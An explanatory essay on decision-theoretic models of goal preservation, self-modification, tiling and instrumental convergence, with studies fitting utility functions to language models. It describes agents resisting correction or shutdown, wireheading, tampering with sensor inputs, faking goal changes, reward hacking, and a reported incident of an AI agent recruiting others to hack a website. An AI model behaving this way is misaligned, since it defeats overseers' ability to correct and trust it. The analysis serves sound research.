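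Suppose an agent has two days and a factory that makes 1,000 clips a day. Its utility for each day is the number of clips made that day divided by 2,000, so a normal day scores 0.5. On the first morning, it can replace this utility function with one that scores every outcome 1. It will run the factory on the first day either way. If it makes the change, it will leave the factory idle on the second day, because nothing it does can then affect its score.

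| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Ignorant | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Realistic | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal, and the realistic agent keeps it. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it expects to run the factory on the second day whatever happens. If it changes its goal, it will get 1,000 clips instead of the 2,000 it expected.

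Everitt and colleagues prove that, for the hedonistic agent, no policy has a higher value than one that always switches to a utility function giving every outcome the top score. This holds even if the agent correctly predicts how it will behave afterwards, because it judges the future by its future goal. Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and submits a command that permanently sets its utility to 1. It then only needs to stop anyone from changing the function back. In the worst case, its only aim would be to survive and keep its score, and it might be hard to stop.

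The ignorant agent assigns the same value to any two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent. It may therefore damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its computer. Agents such as AIXI, which are designed as if their actions could never affect them, are typically ignorant in this sense.

The third theorem says that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, then every policy it later switches to will choose actions that are just as good by its *original* utility function. The proof goes one step at a time:

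1. Suppose the agent's present policy chooses optimally, and it considers switching to a policy that would choose badly after one possible observation, such as a jammed machine.
2. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so the bad choice lowers the expected utility of switching.
3. The agent's original policy would choose well after every observation, so switching to that one would be better.
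4. An optimal agent therefore doesn't switch to the bad policy, and the policy it has at the next step also chooses optimally. The same reasoning then applies to that step.

The agent can still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster. It could even adopt a policy that would perform badly in situations the agent will never reach.

Hibbard had already proved a similar result in 2012. He showed that an agent never modifies itself if it does so only when the change is a strict improvement. A strictly better policy would have to be strictly better after at least one observation, which is impossible because the agent's own policy already picks the best available action and successor after every observation. The assumption about strict improvement is important because it would also stop the ignorant agent in the example from changing its goal, since that agent sees a tie. Everitt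 and colleagues don't need this assumption for realistic agents, which can break ties in any way.

Both proofs assume an agent that discounts later steps, which the standard paperclip maximiser doesn't do. But the reasoning only involves comparing totals, so it seems to apply to a maximiser that doesn't discount as well, provided its life has a fixed end and there is a limit on how many paperclips it can make.

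The hedonistic agent is not an expected paperclip maximiser in the original sense, because it doesn't rank its actions by expected clips. The ignorant agent could be one that has false beliefs about itself. People who say that a maximiser would protect its goal have a realistic agent in mind. So they are right about a well-informed maximiser, but this doesn't tell us which of the three designs a capable AI would have.

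A realistic agent may not be what its designers want. If they got the utility function wrong, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they built it to act at random sometimes so that it keeps exploring, it may remove that feature because random actions produce fewer paperclips on average. The theorem also doesn't stop an agent from tampering with its inputs. An agent whose utility is the number of paperclips a camera counts might keep that goal and still put a photograph of paperclips in front of the camera.

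### When a maximiser would change its goal

A maximiser refuses to change its goal because it expects the change to cost clips. When it expects to gain clips, the same reasoning tells it to go ahead. Bostrom lists four kinds of case:

- *Signalling*: if others can see the agent's goal, a different goal might make them trust it.
- *Others' preferences*: someone may simply want the agent to have a different goal, and reward it for changing.
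- *Goals about goals*: an agent might have the final goal of becoming compassionate, for example.
- *Storage costs*: part of a utility function may take up more resources than it is worth.

The third case can't arise for an agent that cares only about paperclips, but the fourth could. Suppose a maximiser's utility function includes detailed rules about whether clips made of frozen mercury count. Storing the rules uses resources that could make 10 clips. The rules have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever mattering, and if they did, they would save 2,000 clips. Their expected benefit is only 2 clips, so the agent deletes them.

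People sometimes change their final goals on purpose. Bostrom mentions someone who decides to have a child, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake, though they don't particularly like children now. He suggests that this person may already want to become someone who cares in this way, or may want to experience being a parent and accept the new goal as part of that.

To develop the case of signalling, Miller and colleagues describe a game in which an agent would like to promise Alice a reward but can't make her believe it. In a paperclip version, Alice can give the agent enough steel for 5,000 clips, but wants a payment afterwards that would use up 1,000 clips' worth of resources. Once the agent has the steel, paying would leave it with 4,000 clips instead of 5,000, so it wouldn't pay. Alice foresees this and keeps her steel, so the agent gets nothing.

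Now suppose the agent can visibly rewrite its utility function so that breaking a promise counts as a loss of 2,000 clips. After Alice delivers the steel, keeping the promise is worth 4,000 to the new agent and breaking it is worth 5,000 − 2,000 = 3,000, so it keeps the promise. Alice can see this in advance, so she hands over the steel. The change is worth 4,000 clips by the *original* utility function, so the original agent makes it.

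According to Miller and colleagues, in most cases of this kind the agent will expect to do better as measured by its old utility function, it will care how others treat it, and others will be able to at least partly observe its utility function. Proofs that an agent keeps its goal exclude such cases by assumption. Hibbard assumes that the environment can't read the agent's program. Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent observes doesn't depend on how it has modified itself, but Alice's decision relies on that dependence.

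A reputation for honesty might make the change unnecessary if the agent expects to deal with many people. But a large enough gain may be worth losing that reputation. An agent that can rewrite itself also has less to lose, because it could cheat Alice and then change its utility function to win back everyone else's trust. The agent could instead keep its utility function and change how it makes decisions. If Alice could predict the agent as well as the driver predicts the hitchhiker, an agent that used functional decision theory would keep its promise to her without caring about promises for their own sake.

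How much an agent changes its goal depends on the competition it faces. Miller and colleagues expect an agent that is far more powerful than everyone else to keep its goal intact. One that faces a few strong rivals would probably make some changes. Where many similar agents compete and any disadvantage could be fatal, they expect each to give up almost all of its original goal for whatever goal makes others treat it best. In the story that opens their paper, a paperclip maximiser comes to give equal weight to its programmers' desires so that they won't switch it off. It later becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but no longer wants to. To protect its new goal, it searches its own code for a hidden mechanism that might restore the old one.

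They present these cases as counterexamples to a version of the orthogonality thesis on which almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in *every* environment. They accept that almost any such pair fits together in some environment, which is all that the paperclip maximiser needs. The story also requires that the agent can prove it has really changed. If it could fake the change, it would get more clips that way.

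### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent is not instrumentally irrational if it changes its goal, even when the change would result in fewer paperclips. They call instrumental rationality *means-rationality* and separate it from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. People who predict that any superintelligence will protect its goal usually rely only on means-rationality.

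One of their examples, slightly simplified, concerns Marian, whose goal is to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish, and she knows this. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. The argument that she has done nothing irrational goes like this:

1. To be means-irrational, an agent must fail to take a required means to a goal it has.
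2. On the first day, Marian has the goal and paints, so she isn't failing at it.
3. On the second day, she stops painting, but the blue wall is no longer her goal.
4. So there is no time at which she is means-irrational.

The wide reading of the means-end requirement allows something similar, since an agent can comply with it by dropping a goal. Southan and colleagues don't say that Marian gains anything by losing her goal, so she isn't a hedonistic agent. They claim only that means-rationality doesn't forbid giving up a goal. They don't predict that AI systems will do so, and they can accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it.

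Critics reply that step 2 leaves out the button. When Marian decides not to press it, she still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows it won't be unless she keeps that goal. Pressing the button is therefore a necessary means to her goal, and she fails to take it. She makes the mistake when she decides, even though its effect on the wall comes a day later.

Southan and colleagues anticipated this reply. They agree that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself now of means you will need later. If Marian threw away her brushes on the first evening, she would wake up wanting a blue wall and be unable to paint it. But they make an exception when the means she gives up is the goal itself, because then she never fails to achieve a goal she still has.

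The critics answer that an agent is means-irrational if it neglects a means it knows to be necessary to its goal, even if it no longer has that goal by the time the goal goes unmet. This seems the better view. If the exception held, it would also not be means-irrational for Marian to take a poison that would kill her overnight, however much she wanted to finish the wall, because she would have no goals by the time the wall was left unpainted. Defenders of the timing problem could accept that result, but means-rationality would then be a very weak requirement.

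The expected-utility formula is more demanding. Suppose finishing the wall has utility 1 and leaving it unfinished has utility 0. If Marian is certain to finish if she presses the button and certain not to otherwise, pressing it has an expected utility of 1 and not pressing it has 0. A maximiser with her goal would press it, whether or not rationality obliged it to. The timing problem therefore doesn't affect the prediction that a realistic paperclip maximiser keeps its goal. It is a problem for extending that prediction to every rational agent without first showing that such agents choose as a realistic maximiser does.

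### Trusting a successor

The theorem about realistic agents assumes the agent knows the effects of every modification. In practice, an agent might want to build a successor that plans better than it does, and it can't work out in advance everything the successor will do. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* describes agents that create similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. A property *tiles* if each generation passes it on to the next.

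Early research on tiling studied agents that act only on proof. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove from its axioms that the action won't destroy its factory. It wants to build a faster successor with the same axioms and the same rule. It runs into trouble as follows:

1. The agent can prove that the successor will take an action only after proving that the action is safe.
2. The agent doesn't yet know which actions those will be, so it has to show that anything the successor proves safe really is safe.
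3. To do so, it must prove statements of the form "if these axioms prove that the action is safe, then it is safe".
4. By *Löb's theorem*, a result in mathematical logic, a system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if this system proves S, then S" only if it can already prove S.
5. So the agent can approve in advance only those actions that it could have proved safe itself, without relying on the successor's proofs.

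Researchers call this the *Löbian obstacle*. An agent can't trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does, because if a system could prove the statement in step 3 for every S, Löb's theorem would let it prove every S, including 1 = 2.

The agent could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. It could also check only that the successor follows the same rule, without concluding that the successor's actions will be safe. The agent would then be giving up its original standard of proof, and if the rule named particular axioms, no later generation could adopt better ones.

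An expected paperclip maximiser doesn't need proof that a successor's reasoning is sound before building it. If the maximiser makes 1,000 clips a day, and the successor would make 2,000 if its reasoning is sound and none otherwise, the maximiser should build it whenever it is more than 50 per cent confident in that reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Armstrong with noting in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. He did not show that such agents would tile.

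An agent might keep its goal and still want to change other things about itself. For example, an agent that uses causal decision theory and is about to be copied wants to change how it makes decisions so that it will cooperate with its copy. Demski and colleagues use several versions of updateless decision theory to sketch basic results on when expected-utility maximisers tile, meaning that they don't want to change how they make decisions.

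One of their assumptions is that the agent knows exactly what its best future choice will be. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, examines what happens when it doesn't. Any error in this knowledge carries over to the final result without growing, so if the error is worth at most 10 clips, no self-modification can look more than 10 clips better to the agent than leaving itself alone. For the agent to tile fully, the error must shrink to zero as it learns, for every modification it could make. The follow-up doesn't show that an agent's learning will achieve this, so a maximiser might still rewrite itself for an illusory gain of a few clips.

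## What the model predicts and how trained AI systems compare

Bostrom thinks we can predict some of what an expected-utility maximiser will do without knowing what it values. Agents that wanted to make paperclips, calculate digits of pi or count the grains of sand on a beach would all do better if they survived, kept their present goals, became more intelligent, improved their technology and acquired resources. His *instrumental convergence thesis* is that such things make a wide range of final goals easier to achieve in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

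In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow separates the claim that resources would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Only the second claim predicts what an agent will do. For example, being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few people try to become one because it takes a lot of time and usually fails.

### Choosing with a random goal

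Tarsney makes the thesis precise by giving an agent a random goal. The agent moves through a decision tree, where some steps are its own choices and others are left to chance, until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. It maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn at random. The probability distribution for this draw favours no outcome over any other, gives every region of possible utility functions some chance, and almost never produces an agent that values all outcomes equally. Something is a convergent instrumental goal if such an agent is more likely than not to choose it under every distribution that meets these conditions.

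Tarsney defines power as the range of prospects an agent can bring about, where a prospect is either a certain outcome or a gamble. Suppose a factory can make clips, tacks or staples, and the agent must sign one of two contracts:

- Contract A: the factory makes clips.
- Contract B: the agent decides later whether the factory makes clips or tacks.

Half of random agents prefer tacks to clips, so they sign B. The other half prefer clips, which they can get under either contract, so they pick one at random. Ignoring exact ties between products, the chance that a random agent signs B is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. Tarsney proves that a random agent is always more likely to take a branch that offers everything another branch offers plus something else.

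If contract A produced staples instead, neither contract would include everything in the other. B would still offer two products to A's one, and the agent would sign B unless staples were its favourite, so the chance of it signing B would be 2/3. But counting options doesn't always predict what an agent is likely to choose. Suppose the agent can either take a single gamble that favours clips over tacks or choose from a pair of gambles that both favour tacks over clips, with the same chance of staples in all three. Agents that prefer clips take the single gamble and agents that prefer tacks choose from the pair, so a random agent is equally likely to do either.

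Some increases in power attract every agent that cares about anything. Suppose the factory is equally likely to make each of three products, and an upgrade would let the agent raise the chance of any one product to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. A paperclip maximiser would use it to raise the chance of clips from 1/3 to 1/2. If the upgrade might also jam the factory so that it made only staples, the maximiser would still want it as long as that risk was below 1/3. An agent that only wanted to avoid staples would want the upgrade too, but only if the risk was below 1/9.

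Tarsney thinks these results partly support Bostrom's list. Survival doesn't reduce an agent's power and usually increases it, because a destroyed agent can't affect anything, and a surviving one could get roughly the same result by doing nothing. Free information can't reduce the agent's power either, because the agent can ignore it. He is more cautious about resources, because the assumption that money or energy would help with every possible goal requires some idealisation.

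Earlier theorems needed stronger assumptions. In 2016, Benson-Tilsen and Soares studied an agent that moves resources between separate regions of its world under fixed rules. In 2021, Turner and colleagues studied agents that collect discounted rewards as they move through a finite set of states. Tarsney's trees can represent many other situations, and he assumes nothing about rewards.

### Options that power cannot rank

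Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney uses such a case to prove that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what a random agent will choose. With three products, it works like this:

- Plan 1: the agent rules out one product, and the other two are equally likely.
- Plan 2: the agent raises the chance of one product to 60 per cent, and the others have a 20 per cent chance each.

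| Agent | Expected utility of plan 1 | Expected utility of plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Values one product at 1 and the others at 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Values two products at 1 and the other at 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

The paperclip maximiser is like the first agent, so it chooses plan 2. An agent that is easy to please cares more about avoiding the one bad result and chooses plan 1. A way of drawing agents at random could treat all three products alike and still nearly always produce agents close to the first kind, or nearly always produce agents close to the second. So which plan is more likely depends on the goals agents tend to have.

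Prediction is easier when an agent could gain *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser would prefer any other position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Many agents would therefore sacrifice a lot for a good chance of it, unless they already expected to get most of what they wanted. Tarsney thinks convergence may do relatively little to help us predict agents' behaviour in a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and nobody can get close to absolute power.

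An agent can also seek power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, which is presumably true of people and a paperclip maximiser. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he leaves open whether their training will give them values that make power unattractive.

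### What random desires favour

Gallow also gives an agent random desires but finds less support for Bostrom's list. One reason is that his agent can care about how a result comes about. Getting clips under contract A is then a different result from getting them under contract B, and the agent might dislike signing B. If we draw its desires for the three possible results independently from the same distribution, the chance that it signs B is 2/3 instead of 3/4.

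Gallow proves that an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either action in a one-off choice between two. With three or more actions, it is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. Suppose it can choose one result for certain, another for certain, or a gamble with an even chance of either of two other results, and the strength of its desire for each of the four results is drawn from the same bell curve. The gamble is the best option about 30 per cent of the time, and each certain result about 35 per cent. The gamble is best less often because its value is an average of two results, which is less often extremely good or bad.

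Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that lead to more choices later. Suppose an agent sees a different prize on each of ten days and can take only one. Each prize is equally likely to be the one it wants most, so there is a 90 per cent chance that it passes up the first. This bias can favour risking death. Suppose an agent can either stay safe and end the game, or play Russian roulette and choose again if it survives. Gallow finds that, other things being equal, the agent is more likely to play, because more plans begin with playing.

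Gallow concludes that random desires give us no general reason to expect an agent to seek resources, technology or greater intelligence. A reader of the draft expected that, in a more realistic world, most random agents would gain technology and resources early for later use. Gallow answered that there are more plans of this kind, which makes an agent more likely to choose one, but that they also tend to leave more to chance, which makes it less likely. He didn't know which effect would be larger in the reader's example. The reader then objected that a result about pairs of plans can't settle the question. A plan that starts by improving technology may be no more likely to be preferred than any particular plan that doesn't, yet nearly all the best plans could start that way. In the example of the ten prizes, any two plans for taking a prize are equally likely to be preferred, but nine of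 the ten start by waiting. The objection seems right about what the result for pairs can show, but how likely a random agent is to seek technology still depends on the situation.

### What it means to promote a goal

Another doubt about the thesis concerns the meaning of "promote". In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin takes Bostrom to argue that agents have an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes their goals, and that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. The natural reading is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this leaves open what baseline the likelihood is compared with.

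Sharadin rejects three answers with the help of an academic called Artie:

- *More likely than if he did nothing*: if Artie will get a job only by doing nothing, then doing nothing promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than itself.
- *More likely than if he didn't do that particular thing*: a letter to the head of department would guarantee Artie the job. If he didn't write it, he would write to the dean, which would work just as well, so neither letter would count as promoting his goal.
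- *More likely than it was just before*: Artie will probably publish regularly, so he already has a 91 per cent chance of tenure. Publishing now and then would give him 75 per cent, and would count as *harming* his chances even though it is far better than not publishing at all.

Sharadin's solution is to compare each action with a specific alternative. Acquiring extreme resources *rather than none* plausibly promotes almost any goal, but this is dangerous only if agents often face that choice. Acquiring extreme resources *rather than moderate ones* would be more worrying, but it doesn't promote every goal. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. He also argues that a rival account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world fit that goal better, doesn't support the thesis.

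This is a good reason not to generalise from paperclips to every goal, but it doesn't apply to the paperclip maximiser, which always wants more clips. It will seek extreme resources if they would let it make more clips than moderate resources would, after subtracting any clips lost in acquiring them. Even the gum buyer might gain slightly from more resources if success is never quite certain, though a small drawback would then be enough to deter it.

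### Fitting utilities to language models

Experiments can test whether trained AI systems resemble the model. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for utility functions in 23 large language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

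The models' answers varied, so the researchers gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and variance σ², instead of a single number. They then found the values that best fitted the choices, using this formula:

P(model chooses *x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²))

Here Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

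The fit improved with scale, which Mazeika and colleagues tracked mainly by scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. More capable models were more decisive, and their preferences contained fewer cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of random sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models.

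*Utility Engineering* tested whether language models follow expected utility by adding gambles, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, to the list of outcomes the models chose between. It compared the fitted utility of each gamble with the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results. The gap shrank as models became more capable, including when the model had to work out the probabilities itself, as with the result of an election. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utility by preferences between gambles, which makes the two figures agree automatically. Here the scale comes from how consistently the model chooses, so the agreement, though only approximate, is evidence that the models' preferences fit expected utility.

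The researchers also tested whether models value some states as means to others. They described 20 situations in which one starting state was more likely than another to lead to a good result. More capable models came closer to valuing the starting states as means to those results, and the effect disappeared when the stated probabilities were unrealistic. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, whereas a perfect maximiser would always do so.

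The fitted utilities were not much like a paperclip maximiser's. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, discounted future money steeply at first and then more slowly, as people do, whereas the standard maximiser doesn't discount at all. Models tended to give higher utility to outcomes in which an AI gained power without coercion, but this tendency did not grow with capability, whereas aversion to coercive power did. Some of the trade-offs were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones, though a model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

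### Changing the task and the wording

Mazeika and colleagues found that their results held up when the phrasing, language or layout changed. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, changed the task instead, giving five models the same choices either with no context or as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. Each model made 122,500 choices between outcomes from a set of 50.

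The overall ranking was similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings, where 1 means the same order. But about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. In the school essay, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts.

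Wording alone does not explain these shifts. In a separate experiment on one model's preferences between countries, Trhlik and colleagues found significant changes in 37 per cent of comparisons when they changed the task, but in only 10 per cent when they paraphrased the question. They don't establish whether the task changed the model's preferences or its estimate of what the user wanted to read. In either case, an agent with one fixed utility function would exchange lives for money at the same rate whether or not it was writing for Reddit.

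In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether preferences extend sensibly to new cases. For example, a model that prefers saving 100 animals to some other outcome should also prefer saving 200. They built 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each more desirable than the one before, and compared every statement with 30 fixed alternatives. For each ladder and alternative, a model passed if it never became less likely to choose the statement as the statements became more desirable.

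| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Time to reason made more difference than model size, and the largest model did worse than the middle one. The test is strict, since a single small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. Still, the results suggest that a utility function can fit a fixed list of outcomes well without predicting what the model will choose when the outcomes change slightly.

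In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman asked whether models act on these preferences. They first repeated the earlier finding with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, accident reports and translations for a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

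Judges who could not see the incentive preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. When the models were directly urged to try hard, judges preferred the resulting work 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models could have done better. Their work also got worse when winning would fund something harmful, which indicates that they had processed the sponsor's offer. A maximiser with the fitted utilities would have written better for the outcome it ranked higher, if it believed the offer and expected quality to affect who won. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that a model is motivated to bring those outcomes about.

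### Goals in a prompt and goals a model holds

A language model told to make as many paperclips as possible may plan accordingly. If the instruction said thumbtacks, it would plan for thumbtacks instead. The goal comes from the prompt, and the model's disposition is closer to following instructions than to wanting paperclips. To show that a model itself holds a goal, we would need to find it pursuing the same thing across different tasks, without being told to, even when this made it do worse at what it was asked to do.

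The prompt can also come from another AI. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which an AI agent gave hundreds of others the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They adopted the goal and pursued it together, but this doesn't show that any of them would have had it in another setting.

Behaviour alone may not reveal the goal either. An agent that stops using a machine might no longer want clips, or might believe the machine is broken. Levine notes that we can't infer both an agent's goal and its beliefs from its behaviour without further assumptions. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes that a model has a core of values, and that context and reasoning shape which of them it expresses. This would fit the finding that broad rankings survive a change of task while exchange rates do not, but such a core is much looser than a utility function.

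Training can push a system to increase an open-ended quantity even if the system never represents that quantity as a goal. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how researchers trained a language model to write text that another model would score as positive. Its stories kept turning into wedding parties. Once, it ended a story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. The training process was maximising the score, but the model may only have learned that weddings are a good way to continue a story.

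The InstrumentalEval benchmark tests for convergent instrumental goals more directly. According to *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), it contains 76 tasks in six groups based on the classic list, and a second AI model judges whether each answer shows the behaviour. A model might score highly because it calculates that resources would help, or because its training data included many stories in which AIs seize them, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

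In the utility studies, models choose between outcomes or write something, but they are not asked to increase a quantity without limit. A closer test of the paperclip maximiser would put a model in charge of a simulated factory with no target at which to stop. Experimenters could offer it a machine that will probably fail but has the higher expected yield, as in the earlier example with a 0.4 chance of 3,000 clips. They could also vary what it must give up for more clips, then remove the instruction or change the task to see whether it still pursued clips.

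### Agents as active predictors

The studies of fitted utilities assume that a utility function is the right thing to look for. Levine compares this view with *active inference*, a view from theoretical neuroscience in which an agent's goal is itself a kind of prediction. The agent's *goal distribution* gives a high probability to observations it would like to receive. The agent tries to avoid surprise, defined as minus the logarithm of an observation's probability under this distribution. A creature whose goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37 °C finds being cold surprising, so it puts on a coat.

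The agent's beliefs work in a similar way. Exact updating can take too much computation, so the agent considers only a limited family of simple beliefs and adopts the one closest to the exact answer. If the family includes every possible belief, this is ordinary conditionalisation. The view therefore already allows for limited computing power.

To choose a policy, the agent looks for the lowest *expected free energy*:

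expected free energy = expected surprise under the goal distribution − expected information about the hidden state of the world

Both terms are totals over all the steps the agent plans for. Without a goal distribution, an agent that only wanted to avoid surprise would look for somewhere completely predictable, such as a dark, quiet room. The goal distribution makes the room unattractive if the agent prefers to observe something else, and the information term gives the agent a reason to explore.

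We can translate a utility function into a goal distribution by setting the logarithm of each observation's probability equal to its utility, up to a constant. Suppose a counter can show 0 to 3 clips, and each clip is worth 1. Each number must then be about 2.72 times as probable as the one before, which gives probabilities of about 3, 9, 24 and 64 per cent. The surprise falls by exactly 1 with each extra clip, from 3.44 at no clips to 0.44 at three. If we ignore the information term, minimising expected surprise here is the same as maximising the expected count.

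The translation doesn't work for the standard paperclip maximiser. If the counter had no upper limit, the probabilities would keep growing for ever, so they could not add up to one. The goal also concerns what the agent observes, so a photograph of a million clips could satisfy it as well as real ones.

The information term also makes an active predictor value learning for its own sake, whereas a paperclip maximiser values information only if it might lead to more clips. With the counter above, an active predictor would give up about 0.69 of a clip, on average, to see the result of a fair coin toss unrelated to production. Levine regards this as an easier substitute for working out in advance how each piece of information might be useful.

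Initial training teaches language models to predict the next word, which reduces their average surprise at human writing. Learning to predict text doesn't by itself give a model a goal distribution, or a reason to act so that its predictions come true. To find out whether a trained agent has a goal distribution, we would have to infer both what it expects and what it is trying to bring about from the same behaviour. The same problem arises with utilities.
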